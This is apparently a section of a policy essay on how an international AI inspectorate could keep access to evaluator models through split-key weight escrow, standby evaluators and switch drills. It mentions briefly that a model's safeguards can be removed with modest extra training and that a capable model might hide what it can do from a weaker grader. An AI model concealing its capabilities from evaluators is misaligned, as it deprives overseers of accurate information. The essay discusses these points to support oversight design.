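Whoever holds the only key to an encrypted copy can refuse to use it or use it without permission. The ISIA could reduce both risks by dividing the key among several trustees. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which each trustee holds one share and nobody ever has the complete key.

The usual method comes from geometry. Suppose there are five trustees, any three of whom should be able to open the deposit. The key is a number, k. The software picks two random numbers, a and b, which define the curve

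y = k + ax + bx²

Each trustee receives one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve and so reveal k. Two trustees who compare their points learn nothing about k, because for every possible value of k there is a curve that passes through both points. In practice, the software applies the same principle using arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number.

Requiring more shares makes misuse less likely, but it also makes a justified release less likely. Suppose each of the five trustees has an 80% chance of agreeing to a justified release and a 5% chance of being willing to misuse its share. If they act independently, the probabilities of a justified release and of misuse are as follows.

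| Shares required | Chance that a justified release succeeds | Chance that enough trustees would misuse their shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.003% |

Requiring three of five trustees to agree is a less reliable compromise than it looks, because states do not act independently. If Washington persuaded two trustees to refuse, the other three would all have to agree, and the chance of release would fall to 51% (0.8³). The ISIA might give one share each to the United States and China and three to states that depend heavily on neither. The two rivals together could then neither open the deposit nor block its release.

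Trustees can also collude to sell the power to decrypt, a risk that *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) analyses. If the ISIA reuses a key, a single leak of that key also exposes later deposits, so it should create a new key for each deposit. This would not protect a model that had already leaked, since the buyer could keep it for good.

Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are stored. A machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and from then on their security depends on that machine. Splitting the key would probably also remove the export exemption for encrypted technology, because the trustees together would have the means to decrypt the weights.

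### Why a provider might refuse

Software companies rarely want to put their source code in escrow, according to Pinsent Masons. They are more likely to agree if the software was written for one customer, or in return for large fees. An inspectorate that pays $2 million a year would have little bargaining power, so its member states might have to pay for the escrow or require it in the treaty.

The provider's most serious objection is that the weights could be stolen. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that anyone who steals the weights gets the result of that spending. An inspectorate's server room would attract the intelligence services of several countries, and some of those countries might have nationals on the inspectorate's staff. Existing sealed computers have dozens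 of components, and a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights.

Gekker and colleagues propose a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computing inside and accept only a few kinds of request. They suggest that such modules could support multilateral verification, but expect the full device to be several years from production. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that encrypt weights before the weights leave the chip, so that only certain other devices can decrypt them. Scher and Thiergart note that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years. For now, a provider has good reason not to store its newest model on an inspectorate's servers.

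The hardware could also restrict what inspectors see. Gekker and colleagues suggest hiding a model's reasoning and adding small random errors to its output to stop customers from using its answers to copy it. But inspectors need the evaluator's reasoning to check a finding, and random errors would make a disputed test harder to repeat. The ISIA might more readily accept a limit on the number of requests.

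A provider may also fear that the deposit would reveal trade secrets, since the serving software and filters show how it runs its models. This problem is easier to solve, because the provider can deposit the software in a form that machines can run but people cannot easily read, and the agent can run the tests without letting ISIA staff see the files.

Someone with the weights could also misuse the model, because removing its safeguards takes fairly little extra training. The ISIA could agree to use the released copy only for grading transcripts and checking declarations, on machines that record every request. A model used to plan attacks would need stricter conditions, or the ISIA could leave it out of the deposit and use an open-weight model instead.

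The provider could instead deposit an older or weaker model, whose exposure would do it less harm. *Position* (2025) argues for requiring leading AI companies to release small "analog" versions of their frontier models after a delay. It cites evidence that what researchers learn from small models often applies to large ones. The proposal concerns safety research, however, and does not show that a small model can grade as well as a large one. A small model might be good enough to check a declaration against a list of rules, but worse than a large one at noticing that a clever model was hiding what it could do.

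### How long a frozen copy stays useful

Providers now replace models so quickly that an escrowed copy is soon outdated. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers that put the life of a commercial model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24 months. A two-year-old copy could therefore be two to four generations older than the models it has to inspect, and might miss dangerous abilities that it lacks.

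Escrow London's template requires a new deposit after each release, and Codekeeper offers to update deposits daily. The ISIA would want new versions too, but it must not let them overwrite the old ones, because an old version is best for repeating a test that was run on it, even if it is long out of date. The ISIA should keep each version until the time for disputing its findings has passed.

A hostile home state could forbid new deposits and wait for the existing ones to become outdated. At the present rate of progress, a recent copy might stay good enough for new inspections for about a year, though nobody has measured this for evaluators. A year would be long enough to finish open cases and revalidate a replacement, if the ISIA had already identified one.

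### Standby evaluators and causes of failure they share

A standby evaluator is a second model that the inspectorate has tested and can switch to after a cutoff. It protects against more kinds of cutoff than a deposit does, because the inspectorate does not need the first provider's cooperation or anyone's permission to release a file. But it works only if the two models are unlikely to fail at the same time.

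Suppose the ISIA uses two American providers. Each year there is a 4% chance that the US government issues an order covering both. If it does not, each provider has a separate 2% chance of failing for its own reasons, such as bankruptcy. The chance of losing both is

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.02² = 0.040384, or about 4.04%

Without the common order, the probability of losing both would be 0.02² = 0.0004, or 0.04%. The possibility of a common order makes losing both about a hundred times as likely. These probabilities are invented, but the comparison holds whenever a common cause is more likely than two separate failures in the same year.

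| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing every evaluator |
|---|---|
| One American provider | 5.92% |
| Two American providers | 4.04% |
| Three American providers | 4.00% |
| Two providers in different home states, each with its own 4% risk of an order | 0.35% |

A third American provider would barely reduce the risk, while moving the second one to another country would cut it by more than 90%. The last row assumes that the two governments act independently. If there were also a 1% yearly chance of a crisis in which both cut off the ISIA, the risk would be about 1.35%, still a third of the risk with two American providers.

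The events of 2026 suggest that some orders would apply to all American providers and others only to some. The June order named only Anthropic, so an inspectorate with OpenAI as its standby could have carried on. In September, however, the White House reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from AISI. A sanctions listing would stop every American company from supplying the inspectorate.

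Providers in different countries can also fail for the same reason. They may rent machines from the same cloud company or depend on the same American chips. Two evaluators can make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on similar data. The ISIA should check for these shared weaknesses before it relies on a standby evaluator.

### Candidates for a standby

An open-weight model is the easiest standby to protect. The NTIA, an office of the US Commerce Department, has noted that developers cannot withdraw published weights from people who have copies. Some open-weight models are also nearly as good as closed ones. At its introduction in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

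The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so an inspectorate that relied on them alone would exchange one dependency for another. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, by the Centre for Future Generations, makes this point about Europe. The United States might also distrust a Chinese model's assessment of a Chinese company. The supply of new versions is uncertain too. President Xi called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a 2026 conference, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. But Beijing later announced draft export controls that may signal a move away from open weights, according to *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* by the US think tank CNAS.

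A model built jointly by several states would have no single home state. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers", countries outside the two leading ones, pool the early and most expensive stage of training. The inspectorate could also commission a model built only for grading, perhaps by training an open-weight model further. Neither exists yet as a tested evaluator, so both are only candidates for a later standby.

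### Rehearsing the switch

A standby that nobody has used recently may fail when the inspectorate needs it. Its software may be out of date, and the staff may have forgotten how it differs from the main evaluator. The ISIA could send a random tenth of its routine cases to both models every month, which would keep the comparison between them current at modest cost. Twice a year, it could turn off the main evaluator for a week and use only the standby. The results would also show the home state that a cutoff would achieve less than it might hope.

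The drills should include awkward cases, such as a cutoff halfway through an inspection. If the main evaluator has judged 600 of 1,000 transcripts, it would be safer for the standby to judge all 1,000 than only the remaining 400, because otherwise the finding would rest on two different standards. The ISIA should then report any disagreement on the first 600. The machines need enough spare capacity for the standby to judge all 1,000 before the deadline.

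The ISIA should also decide in advance when to switch, so that it does not keep waiting through a slowdown. A written rule could require the switch after 48 hours without service or seven days below the agreed speed, unless the governing council votes to wait.
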